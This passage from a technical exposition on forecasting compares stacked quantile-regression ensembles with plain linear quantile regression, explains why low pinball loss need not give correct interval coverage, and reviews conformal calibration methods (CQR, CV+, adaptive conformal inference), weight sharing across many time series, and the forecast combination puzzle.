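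Susmann and Chambaz give no standard errors, and only about 36 of the 1,453 materials lie beyond each of the most extreme quantiles. The differences in the tails are therefore much less certain than the one at the median. Random folds may also make the flexible methods look slightly better than they are, if closely related materials end up on both sides of a split.

### Thirty-four datasets

The benchmark by Fakoor and colleagues provides the broadest evidence. It covers 34 regression datasets, eight from the UCI repository and 26 from OpenML, both public collections that machine-learning researchers use for testing. They split each dataset at random into 72% for training, 18% for validation and 10% for testing, and average the results over five splits. Every method forecasts 99 quantiles, from 0.01 to 0.99, and is scored by the weighted interval score (WIS).

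Three of the library's six candidates are neural networks. One assumes a normal distribution and predicts its mean and variance, another takes the quantile level as an extra input, and the third outputs all 99 quantiles at once. The other three are a quantile forest, a variant whose splits are more random, and gradient-boosted trees. The library does not include linear quantile regression on the raw inputs, so the benchmark does not show how much any ensemble gains over it.

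The new method, deep quantile aggregation (DQA), is the most flexible form of the neural-network weighting described earlier. Fakoor and colleagues compare it with the six candidates and four existing ways of combining them: the plain average, the median, QRA, and factor QRA, which first compresses the candidates' forecasts into a few common factors. They divide each method's WIS by DQA's, so a ratio above 1 means the method did worse than DQA.

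DQA had the lowest average score. QRA and factor QRA came next, ahead of every single candidate and both simple combinations. They did not beat DQA on any dataset, and on some their scores were up to 50% worse. The average result is good for a meta-learner with seven coefficients per level. It suggests that much of the benefit comes from the quality of the candidates and from fitting some combination of them, with the elaborate weights adding more on certain datasets.

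Those datasets are the predictable ones. Fakoor and colleagues order the 34 by the share of the outcome's variance that the forecast median explains, and DQA's lead over the other methods grows with that share. This is at least partly arithmetic. Suppose the outcome has a standard deviation of 1 and the best possible forecast explains 99% of its variance, so the unavoidable error has a standard deviation of 0.1. If a method's forecasts add an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the total becomes 0.112 and the score is 12% worse. If the best forecast explains only 19% of the variance, the unavoidable error is 0.9, and the same extra error worsens the score by less than 0.2%. In a footnote, Fakoor and colleagues suggest that simple averages have won several forecasting contests partly because all reasonable methods perform similarly when noise dominates.

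Two details of the set-up favour DQA. The explained share is calculated from DQA's own median forecasts on the test data, so a dataset on which DQA happens to do well moves towards the predictable end of the chart. DQA's network sizes, dropout rates and penalties were also tuned, whereas QRA had no settings to tune. Neither detail is likely to explain a gap of 50%, but they could matter where the methods perform similarly.

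### Independent tests of the meta-learner

Linear quantile regression has done better as a meta-learner in other tests on time series. In Dudek's study of electricity demand in 35 countries, with all earlier hours of the year as training data, the pinball loss, averaged over 99 levels and expressed as a share of demand, was 0.669% for linear quantile regression and 0.657% for a quantile forest. The forest had the lower loss in 16 countries and the linear method in ten, with nine tied to two decimals. Half of the average gap comes from Luxembourg, where the loss was 0.90% for the linear method and 0.69% for the forest. A Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether an average difference in loss is larger than chance would produce, significantly favoured the forest in one of the 35 countries, but with 100 test hours per country it could have missed modest differences.

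Dudek, Orzeszko and Fiszeder, in *Probabilistic Forecasting Cryptocurrencies Volatility*, used a similar design for the daily variance of Bitcoin's price. Twelve models gave point forecasts from 2019 to 2021. For each day of 2021, the meta-learners trained on all earlier days and predicted 99 quantiles. The competing approach was very simple. It takes a single model's point forecast, adds each of that model's past errors to it, and reads the quantiles off the resulting collection of values (after some smoothing). The average continuous ranked probability scores, in units of 0.0001 and with all methods working on the logarithm of the variance, were:

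| Method | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression plus past errors | 9.45 | 3.56 |
| Regression on the last day, week and month, plus past errors | 9.53 | 3.54 |
| Linear quantile regression as meta-learner | 9.57 | 3.48 |
| Quantile forest as meta-learner | 9.76 | 3.24 |

The three-input regression in the second row did as well as a linear combination of twelve models that included neural networks and forests. Their order reverses when the score is the median over days instead of the mean, because a few very volatile days dominate the mean. Stacking brought no clear gain here on either score. Dudek and colleagues also gave the meta-learners the three variance inputs directly, which did not help, probably because the twelve forecasts already contained that information. The linear meta-learner's quantiles crossed in nearly 12% of forecasts.

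The result was different for French electricity prices. *Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices* (2024) covers the turbulent years 2020 and 2021, when the leading methods behaved very differently from one another and none was reliable. Updating the weights online while adjusting the intervals based on past errors significantly outperformed every other approach. Combining methods helps more when they fail in different ways. The Bitcoin models mostly drew on the same few past variances and many were nearly equally good, so combining them could add little.

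### When the plain method is the better choice

The case for plain quantile regression is clearest when the true relationship is nearly linear, or becomes so after a simple change to the inputs. In the simulated formula above, adding the square of X₁ as a column lowers the linear model's expected median loss from 0.064 to 0.044, compared with 0.040 for the true median. That one extra coefficient gives almost all the improvement that a library of flexible methods could. Someone who knows the subject can often guess such terms, such as a logarithm of price or a separate effect for Saturdays, so an ensemble should be compared with this improved linear model.

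Small samples also favour the plain method, provided there are few inputs. Even if the truth is linear, estimating r coefficients from n points adds to the loss. For normal errors, the formula from the section on oracle inequalities implies that the loss rises, relative to that of the true quantile, by about

- 0.79 r/n at the median,
- 2.2 r/n at τ = 0.95,
- 7.0 r/n at τ = 0.99.

With six coefficients and 200 days, the increases are 2%, 7% and 21%. Flexible methods effectively estimate many more than six quantities, and an ensemble adds error from choosing weights. Phella's result for British inflation, where the one-input regression performed better, is consistent with this. But the increase depends on r/n, not on n alone. On the perovskite data, a linear model has 57 coefficients, and the formula gives an increase of 3% at the median and 14% at τ = 0.975. Some of the super learner's advantage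 there may come from steadier estimates, and a penalty on the linear model's coefficients might have reduced that advantage.

The case for linear quantile regression at extreme levels is more mixed. Its estimates also become less precise there, as the list above shows. But it uses every data point to determine the slopes, while a forest uses only the outcomes in a few leaves and can never forecast more than the largest outcome in its training data. The perovskite losses are consistent with this advantage. The linear method beat boosted trees and both forests at 0.025 and 0.975 for formation energy, and was the best single candidate at 0.975 for the bandgap. The super learner that included it did better still, so the main conclusion is that it belongs in the library. When the tail has too few outcomes to fit weights, there is also a case for using it alone.

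Some users need coefficients more than the last few per cent of accuracy. With plain quantile regression, an economist can report a slope, such as those in Koenker's Belgian food data, and its standard error. A weighted ensemble has no such slope, and its weights describe the candidate forecasts, not the households. Linear quantile regression used as a meta-learner has coefficients, but they are hard to interpret because they apply to forecasts that nearly duplicate each other. If the true relationship is strongly curved, the plain coefficients only summarize it, and a much lower loss from a flexible method is a useful warning of this.

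Finally, cross-validating a library of methods takes more computing than fitting a linear quantile regression. The count of 55 fits for a library of five is too low when the library includes flexible methods, because they need tuning. In the benchmark by Fakoor and colleagues, the possible settings for boosted trees alone make 1,458 combinations, and the software trains a separate model for each of the 99 levels. Linear quantile regression has nothing to tune. The difference hardly matters to a forecaster with one dataset and an afternoon, but for one who refits thousands of series every night, it can be reason enough to choose linear quantile regression.

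When none of these reasons is decisive, the analyst can measure the gain. The plain regression and the ensemble should forecast the same held-out points, with the ensemble's forecasts coming from an outer round of cross-validation. The analyst then takes the difference in pinball loss at each point. Pairing the losses this way makes the comparison much more sensitive, because a day that is hard to forecast raises both. Suppose that over 400 days the bakery's ensemble has an average loss of 4.7 and the regression 4.9, and that the daily differences have a standard deviation of 3. The standard error of the average difference is 3/√400 = 0.15, so the gap of 0.2 is only 1.3 standard errors. This calculation treats the days as independent, which makes the standard error a little too small. On such evidence the bakery has little reason to maintain five models instead of one.

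## Why low quantile loss does not guarantee coverage

Many people read quantile forecasts as prediction intervals. A grid operator with next-day sunlight forecasts at τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.9 expects the outcome to land between them four days out of five. Every method so far picks candidates and weights by pinball loss, but forecasts with nearly minimal loss can produce intervals whose coverage is far from 80%.

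### One error, two very different penalties

If the outcome is standard normal, its 0.9 quantile is 1.28. A forecast that is 0.3 too low has 83.7% of outcomes below it instead of 90%, but its expected pinball loss is only about 5% higher, at 0.1844 instead of 0.1755. If the 0.1 quantile forecast is also too high by 0.3, the interval meant to contain 80% of outcomes contains only 67.4%, while the loss at each end is only about 5% above the minimum. A loss gap of about that size was too small to separate from noise in the bakery's 400 days of paired comparisons.

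If a quantile forecast is off by a small amount d, and the outcomes have density f at the true quantile, the share of outcomes below the forecast changes by about f × d, while the expected loss rises by about f × d²/2. Halving the error to 0.15 therefore roughly halves the coverage shortfall, to 2.9 percentage points, but cuts the extra loss by about three quarters, to 1.2%.

Correct coverage does not guarantee low quantile loss either. If the bakery's demand is between 60 and 140 loaves on 80% of days, the bakery can forecast that interval every day and get correct 80% coverage while ignoring the weather, the price and the day of the week.

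Minimizing quantile loss does correct coverage when the only adjustment is a constant shift. If a constant c is added to every forecast q(x), the expected loss changes with c at the rate P(Y ≤ q(x) + c) − τ. The loss is therefore lowest when a share τ of outcomes falls at or below the shifted forecast, so a constant shift can always improve a forecast with the wrong coverage. Linear quantile regression makes this shift automatically on the training data through its intercept, even if the true relationship is curved, but a weighted ensemble has no intercept.

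### Coverage in the experiments

In the simulation with independent data, the super learner of Susmann and Chambaz had the lowest loss at every level. These are the shares of 1,000 new outcomes that fell inside each method's intervals, after training on 1,000 points:

| Method | 80% interval | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear quantile regression | 79.9% | 89.5% | 94.4% |
| Quantile neural network | 79.1% | 88.6% | 93.6% |
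| Quantile additive model | 89.2% | 97.6% | 99.7% |
| Quantile forest | 92.0% | 96.7% | 98.5% |
| Boosted trees | 53.1% | 66.5% | 78.6% |
| Super learner | 73.0% | 89.7% | 97.4% |

At the 80% level, the super learner's coverage fell seven percentage points short of the target. Linear quantile regression's coverage was almost exact, even though its loss was about three times as high at both ends of the interval. At 90%, the super learner's coverage was the closest to the target of all the methods. The reported losses do not fit the printed formula, as explained earlier, but all methods were tested on the same data.

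Linear quantile regression achieved its coverage with much wider intervals. The average interval score of an 80% interval is ten times the sum of the average pinball losses at τ = 0.1 and 0.9. This score was 1.15 for the super learner and 3.4 for the linear method. The score is the width plus a penalty for misses, so the super learner's intervals were at most 1.15 wide on average. If the linear method's errors were roughly normal, its intervals were about 2.5 wide.

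The coverage of the super learner's 80% intervals fell from 82.7% with 250 training points to 77.2% with 500 and 73.0% with 1,000, even though its loss kept improving. The likely cause is that choosing weights by loss favoured boosted trees, which had the lowest loss of any candidate at τ = 0.1 and 0.9 with 500 or more points, although their 80% intervals contained only 53% of outcomes.

On the perovskite data, the cross-validated coverage was as follows:

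| Method | Formation energy, 80% | 90% | 95% | Bandgap, 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear quantile regression | 76.1% | 86.0% | 89.5% | 76.4% | 86.2% | 88.4% |
| Neural network | 70.5% | 78.2% | 82.0% | 74.7% | 82.0% | 83.7% |
| Quantile forest | 94.6% | 97.4% | 98.7% | 95.6% | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| Boosted trees | 57.9% | 71.6% | 84.4% | 59.9% | 74.9% | 83.7% |
| Super learner | 79.9% | 90.7% | 96.4% | 68.8% | 90.1% | 97.2% |

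For formation energy, the super learner had both the lowest losses and the best coverage at all three levels. The forests' intervals were too wide and the trees' too narrow, and these errors seem to have offset each other. For the bandgap, the super learner's coverage was again closest to the target at 90% and 95%, but its 80% intervals fell 11 percentage points short of 80% coverage, about ten times the standard error for 1,453 materials. The many bandgaps at or near zero may contribute to this shortfall, because if a material's bandgap is zero, a lower limit of 0.01 counts as a miss but adds almost nothing to the loss.

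In the autoregressive simulation, all three online methods produced intervals that were too narrow. The super learner had the lowest coverage in all twelve combinations of error correlation and interval, even though it had the lowest loss in most settings. With uncorrelated errors, its 80% intervals contained 70.9% of outcomes, compared with 71.7% for exponentially weighted averaging (EWA) and 71.8% for Bernstein online aggregation (BOA). With a correlation of 0.99, the super learner's 95% intervals contained 86.0% of outcomes.

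The solar forecasts had better coverage. Averaged over the seven sites, the figures were:

| Method | 80% interval | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super learner | 80.4% | 88.3% | 92.7% |
| EWA | 81.3% | 89.6% | 93.4% |
| BOA | 84.4% | 91.4% | 94.8% |

The super learner's 80% intervals had coverage closest to 80% at five of the seven sites. For wider intervals the ranking reverses, and BOA's coverage was closest to the target on average at 95%. With one year of data, the standard error of coverage at each site is about two percentage points at the 80% level, so most differences between methods at a single site could be due to chance.

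Averages over many datasets can hide such failures. In the 34-dataset benchmark of Fakoor and colleagues, the 80% intervals from deep quantile aggregation (DQA) had close to 80% coverage on average, but not on every dataset. Quantile regression averaging had the same problem. The plain average and the median of the candidates tended to cover too much, but still covered too little on some datasets.

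### Conformalized quantile regression

Conformal prediction uses held-out errors to set the width of an interval. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, applied it to quantile forecasts. Their method, CQR, works with any quantile forecaster, including an ensemble. Let α be the miss rate, 0.2 for an 80% interval. The steps are:

1. Split the data at random into a training part and a calibration part with m points. Run the whole ensemble procedure, including the folds and the weights, on the training part alone.
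2. Forecast the lower and upper quantiles for every calibration point, and compute its score, which is the larger of (lower − y) and (y − upper). The score is positive if the outcome y is outside the interval and negative if it is inside.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up. Call it s.
4. For a new case, issue the interval from lower − s to upper + s.

Suppose the bakery has nine calibration days, with scores of −22, −15, −12, −9, −6, −2, 3, 7 and 18 loaves. For an 80% interval, s is the 8th smallest score, since 0.8 × 10 = 8. So s = 7, and a forecast of 90 to 140 loaves becomes 83 to 147. If the original intervals had been too wide, s would have been negative and the intervals would have shrunk.

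Whatever the quality of the ensemble, the guarantee requires only that the calibration days and the new day are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new day's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10 among the ten scores. The interval contains the outcome if the rank is 8 or lower, which has probability 80%. In general, the coverage is at least 1 − α and, if there are no ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(m + 1).

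The held-out points must not have influenced the weights. The ensemble's own out-of-fold table cannot serve as held-out data, because the weights minimise the loss on those same outcomes, which makes its errors too small.

If the bakery needs only the 0.9 quantile to decide how much to bake, it can use only the scores y − upper. It sorts them from smallest to largest and adds the one in position 0.9(m + 1), rounded up, to its forecast. Romano and colleagues also adjust the two ends of an interval separately, which controls the misses on each side. The adjustment is essentially the constant shift that minimises pinball loss on the calibration data, so it often lowers the loss too. In *Reliable Real-Time Value at Risk Estimation via Quantile Regression Forest* (2026), quantile forests for portfolio losses covered too little even with larger samples. The conformal adjustment brought their coverage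 to the target and reduced their pinball loss, with larger reductions at more extreme levels.

The adjustment needs many points at high quantile levels. The position cannot exceed m, so m must be at least τ/(1 − τ), which is 9 points at τ = 0.9, 39 at 0.975 and 199 at 0.995, a level used in the M5 contest. With fewer points, only an infinite forecast satisfies the guarantee.

The 80% is an average over possible calibration sets. Coverage varies from one set to another, with a standard deviation of about 4 points if m is 99 and 1.3 points if m is 999. The 80% is also an average over all inputs, so a bakery whose intervals contain demand on 50% of Saturdays and 85% of other days has 80% coverage overall. Fakoor and colleagues note that no method can guarantee coverage for each value of the inputs without assumptions about the data.

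CQR adds the same adjustment s to every interval, so any variation in width from case to case comes from the quantile forecasts. In a simulation by Romano and colleagues with a 90% target, fixed-width conformal intervals had an average length of 2.91, while CQR intervals around a quantile forest averaged 1.99, both with coverage of about 91%. A low pinball loss is therefore still valuable after the adjustment, because it leads to shorter intervals.

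### CV+ and nested folds

CQR takes data away from training. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, developed a cross-validated alternative called CV+, in which every point serves for both training and calibration. In the quantile version of Fakoor and colleagues it goes like this:

1. Split the n points into V folds, and train the forecaster V times, each time without one fold.
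2. For each point i, use the model that did not see it to compute the two errors, lower − y and y − upper.
3. For a new case, let each point i propose an upper limit, equal to the upper forecast for the new case by the model that did not see i, plus i's upper error. Sort the n proposals and take the one in position (1 − α/2)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. Do the same for the lower limit, subtracting the lower errors and counting from the top.

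With 1,000 days and α = 0.2, the upper limit is the 901st smallest of the 1,000 proposals. It would be simpler to train one final model on all the data and add the out-of-fold errors to its forecasts, but Barber and colleagues show that this method has no coverage guarantee for leave-one-out errors. They construct a case with zero coverage, using a learning algorithm that is always less accurate when trained on n points than on n − 1.

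The guarantee of CV+ is weaker than that of CQR. For exchangeable data, and a learning algorithm that ignores the order of the points, the coverage is at least

1 − 2α − min{ 2(1 − 1/V)/(n/V + 1), (1 − V/n)/(V + 1) },

which is never lower than 1 − 2α − √(2/n). With 1,000 points and ten folds, a nominal 80% interval is certain to cover only 58%. A later version of the bound, in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), reduces the last term from 1.8 to 1.4 points in this example. The main loss comes from the factor of 2, which Barber and colleagues prove cannot be removed without further assumptions in the leave-one-out case.

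The 58% is a worst case from contrived examples. Coverage approaches 1 − α if removing a few points hardly changes the forecasts. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) reports that CV+ typically covers near or above the target in practice.

Calibrating an ensemble is more complicated because its weights already come from cross-validation. The calibration errors for a fold must come from an ensemble whose candidates and weights were both fit without that fold. Fakoor and colleagues get these errors from the outer round of cross-validation described earlier, which shares its folds with the inner round.

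With five candidates and ten folds, nested CV+ takes 275 fits, compared with 55 for CQR. CV+ also requires keeping all ten ensembles to make a forecast, so CQR is the natural choice unless data are limited, in which case CV+ is.

Fakoor and colleagues applied nested CV+ to DQA on their 34 datasets. The adjusted 80% intervals covered at least 80% of outcomes on every dataset, far above the worst-case bound. They were usually at most 30% longer than the unadjusted intervals, and never more than 75% longer. They were still clearly shorter than the intervals from the plain average, and slightly longer than those from quantile regression averaging.

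### The Conformalized Super Learner

CQR and CV+ adjust the ensemble's interval after combining the candidates. Wu, Leisen and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Super Learner*, reverse the order. They make a conformal interval for each candidate and combine the intervals by a weighted majority vote. The split version has these steps:

1. Divide the data into a training and a calibration part. On the training part, find the super learner weights by cross-validation and fit every candidate.
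2. Use the calibration part to give each candidate its own interval with miss rate α.
3. For a new case, keep every value y that lies in the intervals of candidates with more than half the total weight.

Suppose three candidates have weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and their intervals for tomorrow are 80–120, 90–140 and 100–150 loaves. Values from 80 up to 90 get 0.40 of the vote, values from 90 to 140 get at least 0.60, and values above 140 get at most 0.25, so the combined interval is 90–140.

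For exchangeable data, the combined set is guaranteed to cover the outcome with probability at least 1 − 2α. The set can miss the outcome only if candidates with at least half the total weight miss it. Each candidate misses with probability at most α, so the expected weight of those that miss is also at most α. By Markov's inequality, this weight reaches 1/2 with probability at most α/(1/2) = 2α. The argument requires the weights to be fixed before the calibration data come in.

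If one candidate has more than half the weight, it decides every vote, so the combined interval is exactly that candidate's interval and the guarantee improves to 1 − α. The forecaster can tell from the training data whether one candidate has this majority. If several candidates together have more than half the weight and nearly always miss on the same days, the bound is also close to 1 − α.

The worst case arises when two candidates have a weight of 1/2 each and never miss on the same day. The combined set contains only values that are in both intervals, so it misses twice as often as either candidate. In practice, candidates tend to miss together on very unusual days. Wu and colleagues ran simulations with 90% intervals, for which the lower bound on coverage is 80%, and found coverage between 90.1% and 91.6% in all settings. With 1,000 points, the intervals were at most about 2.5% wider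 than those from the correct model.

There is also a full version, which refits every candidate for each possible value of the new outcome instead of splitting the data. Its guarantees hold only as the sample grows. The weights and the intervals come from the same data, so candidates whose intervals happen to be too narrow may get more weight.

A drawback of the vote is that it often just selects one candidate. In three of the four simulated settings, with 1,000 points, one candidate had more than half the weight in 80% to 96% of runs. The same happened with data on creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, from 5,027 people. A random forest had about 0.57 of the weight, so the combined intervals were the forest's. They contained 91.4% of test outcomes and were 5% shorter than those of ordinary linear regression.

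The published method also differs from a quantile ensemble, because its weights minimise squared error and most of its candidates predict the mean. Wu and colleagues suggest CQR for each candidate as an extension, and the 1 − 2α proof would cover that, since it allows any weights that depend only on the training part. For someone who already has a quantile ensemble, CQR around the combined forecast seems better. It uses the same data split, guarantees 1 − α coverage whatever the weights are, and still benefits from the candidates' errors cancelling out. The vote, however, shows where the candidates agree and lets each have a score suited to its type.

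### When the data are not exchangeable

The ranking argument does not hold for time-ordered data, because tomorrow's score may be distributed differently from last year's. If the bakery calibrates an 80% interval on normal errors and their standard deviation then rises by a quarter, the interval contains about 69% of outcomes. None of the guarantees above applies, including the 1 − 2α ones, and more calibration data from the old period does not help.

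Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate with one that changes after every outcome. Let α_t be the rate used to build the interval for day t, and let err_t be 1 if the outcome missed the interval and 0 if not. Then

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where γ is a step size. With a target of α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045 and so widens the next interval, while a hit raises it by 0.0005. The two balance when one day in ten is a miss.

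This rule has a guarantee for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an opponent. After T days, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ) / (Tγ).

The proof uses only the fact that α_t cannot leave the range from −γ to 1 + γ. Once α_t falls below zero, the interval is infinite, so the next day is a hit and α_t rises again. The bound tightens slowly when the step size γ is small. With α_1 = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, it is 18 percentage points after 1,000 days and 1.8 after 10,000. With γ = 0.05, it is 1.9 points after 1,000 days, but the interval widths then vary much more from day to day.

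Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on the daily volatility of 12 stocks with 90% intervals. With a fixed α_t, coverage was far from 90% for long stretches on four of the stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive version, coverage stayed within the range expected from chance alone.

Long-run coverage alone is a weak requirement. A forecaster who issues an infinite interval on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth has exactly 90% coverage, but the intervals give no information about the outcome. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), the follow-up by Gibbs and Candès, bounds the coverage error over shorter stretches without requiring the size of the shift to be known, and allows the model to be refitted over time. In its analysis, the update for α_t is a gradient step on the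 pinball loss of α_t as a forecast of β_t at level α, where β_t is the largest miss rate at which day t's interval would still have contained the outcome. The online methods use the same kind of step for their weights.

*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) examines how much extra cumulative error the coverage requirement causes. It also notes that shrinking the step sizes at a suitable rate preserves long-run coverage. For independent data with fixed, bounded scores, this also lets the threshold converge to the correct quantile.

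Susmann and Chambaz recommend these adaptive methods for their online super learner, and CQR or CV+ for the independent case, but did not test any of them. The approach that did best on French electricity prices worked similarly. A forecaster who adjusts intervals in this way should report pinball loss alongside coverage, because the adjusted intervals can meet the coverage target while being far too wide on some days and far too narrow on others.

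## Combining forecasting models over many time series

A retailer usually forecasts thousands of series, each for several days ahead and at several quantile levels, and must decide which of these forecasts should use the same weights. Suppose the bakery is now a chain of 300 shops that uses five candidates to forecast demand for each of the next seven days at τ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Each backtest window is a held-out week with 300 × 7 = 2,100 outcomes.

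| A separate set of weights for each | Number of weights | Outcomes behind each set |
|---|---|---|
| (one set for the whole chain) | 5 | 2,100 |
| quantile level | 15 | 2,100 |
| day ahead | 35 | 300 |
| shop | 1,500 | 7 |
| shop, day ahead and quantile level | 31,500 | 1 |

The weights in the last row have to be restricted in some way. Suppose one shop sold 130 loaves on Tuesday, and two candidate models had forecast 120 and 150 for the 0.9 quantile. Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give exactly 130 and a loss of zero, but a 0.9 quantile should lie above the outcome on nine days out of ten. Fitting the weights at τ = 0.1 would also pull the forecast towards 130, so the interval between the two quantiles would shrink towards a point.

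Estimating one set of weights for the whole chain uses far more data, but the 2,100 outcomes provide less information than 2,100 independent ones would, because all the shops share the same week's weather and holidays. A single set also gives a candidate the same weight for tomorrow and for next week, even if that candidate forecasts well only for tomorrow.

Shared weights also depend on the scale of the series. A shop that sells 2,000 loaves a day adds about twenty times as much pinball loss as one that sells 100, so the weights mostly suit the large shops. This weighting is appropriate if a loaf costs the same everywhere. Otherwise the analyst can use the scaled quantile loss, which divides each series' loss by the average size of its past changes, for instance from one Monday to the next.

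### Penalties that control the sharing

Hasson and colleagues, who proved the oracle inequality for trained meta-learners, also built a forecasting method that uses the data to determine how much the weights are shared. Every combination of series, step ahead and quantile level has its own model weights, which are non-negative and sum to one. The method chooses the weights that minimise the pinball loss on a backtest window plus three penalties, with strengths α₁, α₂ and α₃, for weights that vary across series, steps ahead and quantile levels.

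The penalties use entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is spread. Take one candidate and let w_1, …, w_m be its weights in m shops. The penalty is

Σ_i s_i log s_i, where s_i = exp(w_i) / Σ_j exp(w_j).

It is lowest when all the weights are equal. With two shops, it is −0.693 for weights of 0.5 and 0.5, −0.650 for 0.2 and 0.8, and −0.582 for 0 and 1. As α₁ grows, the weights become the same in every shop. The method is the one in the last row of the table above when all three strengths are zero, and the one in the first row when all three are very large.

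Hasson and colleagues describe this behaviour, but the formula in their appendix does something different. Its sum over j runs over the other two dimensions, so a large α₁ would hold a shop's weights constant across days and quantile levels and let them differ between shops. A fourth penalty, on the sum of the weights' absolute values, is meant to control how far the method favours a single candidate. For non-negative weights that sum to one, this sum is always one, so the penalty as written has no effect.

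To choose the strengths, the method needs two backtest windows:

1. Train the candidates on the data before the first window, forecast that window, and fit the weights with some trial values of the penalty strengths.
2. Retrain the candidates on the data before the second window, apply the weights from step 1, and record the pinball loss.
3. Repeat the fitting and scoring with other strengths, and keep those with the lowest loss on the second window.
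4. Refit the weights on the second window with the chosen strengths, retrain the candidates on all the data, and forecast.

With only one window, penalty strengths of zero would always give the lowest loss, because a penalty can only worsen the fit to the window used to fit the weights. Each candidate trains three times, so the computation is modest. However, the final weights come from the second window alone, so anything unusual about those weeks directly affects the forecast.

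### Results on five datasets

Hasson and colleagues tested the method with six candidates: two classical methods (ARIMA and exponential smoothing), a method that resamples past values, two neural networks and a boosted-tree method. The loss in the table is twice the total pinball loss divided by the total size of the outcomes, averaged over τ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The best candidate is the one that was best in hindsight, and the selector is the one with the lowest loss on the second backtest window.

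| Dataset | Best candidate | Selector | Average | Median | Weights, no penalties | Weights with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 24 hours ahead | 0.0536 | 0.0560 | 0.0616 | 0.0549 | 0.0475 | 0.0494 |
| Traffic, 24 hours | 0.0987 | 0.0987 | 0.1458 | 0.1230 | 0.0986 | 0.0940 |
| M4 daily, 14 days | 0.0330 | 0.0332 | 0.0431 | 0.0351 | 0.0280 | 0.0266 |
| Wikipedia visits, 7 days | 0.3311 | 0.3339 | 0.3866 | 0.3489 | 0.3366 | 0.3187 |
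| Rossmann sales, 90 days | 0.1193 | 0.1201 | 0.1556 | 0.1323 | 0.1979 | 0.1663 |

The penalised weights did best on three datasets. On traffic, the whole gain came from the penalties, since the unpenalised weights only matched the best candidate. On electricity, the penalties raised the loss by 4%. The unpenalised weights did surprisingly well there, given that each set was fitted to only one outcome. Electricity use repeats from day to day, so a candidate that is too low for one customer at 6 p.m. today will often be too low at 6 p.m. tomorrow, and separate weights can correct for that.

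The penalised weights clearly failed on the sales data from Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions. Their loss was 26% higher than that of the simple median and 39% higher than that of exponential smoothing alone. They also did worse than the plain average, although Hasson and colleagues describe their method as a significant improvement on that average.

Another of their baselines suggests why. It tries the plain average of every subset of candidates and keeps the subset with the lowest loss on the second window. Single candidates count as subsets, so the winner must have done at least as well as ARIMA on that window. But on the next 90 days its loss was 0.160, against 0.120 for ARIMA. The ranking had changed between quarters, and penalties on uneven weights don't protect against that.

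Hasson and colleagues ran the experiments five times, always on the same final window, so the reported spread measures only the randomness of training. They also dropped exponential smoothing from the model library for the Wikipedia data because its errors were too large, but a forecaster may not know that in advance.

Hasson and colleagues then added random noise to the candidates' forecasts to check whether the method could adapt to it. When the noise grew with the number of steps ahead, every candidate's loss on electricity rose to at least 0.37, but the combination with penalised weights had a loss of only 0.059. If the noise had been drawn anew for each window, even the best blend of six forecasts with independent errors of those sizes would have had a loss of about 0.3. They kept the noise the same in all windows, so the weights could probably learn to cancel it. The test therefore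 gives no evidence about errors that differ from week to week.

### The forecast combination puzzle

The good results for fitted weights conflict with a long tradition in economics. In 2004, Stock and Watson compared many ways of combining forecasts of output growth in seven countries. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), combinations did well against single models, but the best ones often adapted little or not at all to the data. Stock and Watson called this the forecast combination puzzle. It seems odd that fitted weights should do worse than equal weights, since equal weights are a special case of fitted weights.

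The standard explanation is estimation error, which *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, traces through work by Timmermann, by Smith and Wallis and by Claeskens and others. The gain from optimal weights can be small enough for this error to cancel it. For example, suppose two unbiased forecasts of bread sales have errors with standard deviations of 10 and 11 loaves and a correlation of 0.8. The mean squared error is lowest, at 96.8, when the first forecast has a weight of 0.73. Equal weights give 99.25, so knowing the optimal weights exactly reduces the mean squared error by only 2.45.

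Estimating the weight from n past outcomes adds about 96.8/n to the error. The fitted weight is therefore better on average only if n is above about 40, which is ten years of quarterly data. With K candidates, this added error is about K − 1 times as large.

Estimation error in the weights adds more to the loss for quantiles in the tails. Estimating K − 1 free weights is like estimating K − 1 coefficients in a linear quantile regression, so the earlier formula for normal errors applies. With ten candidates and 100 independent outcomes, estimation adds about 7% to the pinball loss at the median and 20% at τ = 0.95. Requiring non-negative weights reduces the added loss.

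Elliott (2011) explains why even the best weights often improve little on a plain average. If no single source of error dominates, the plain average does almost as well as the best weights when there are many candidates. Errors that all the candidates share, such as those from a recession nobody foresaw, don't affect the comparison, because any weights that sum to one leave them unchanged. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) extends the argument to whole distributions combined by averaging their probabilities, and gives conditions under which equal weights are optimal even with unlimited data.

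*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) examines tests for comparing forecast combinations. In the usual set-up, to a first approximation, the noise in estimated weights adds no variability to the test statistic. This can happen when the loss is flat near the best weight, as in the bread example, where a weight that is wrong by 0.1 raises the error by only 0.45 from 96.8. When differences are that small, a comparison on a few dozen outcomes can easily miss a real gain.

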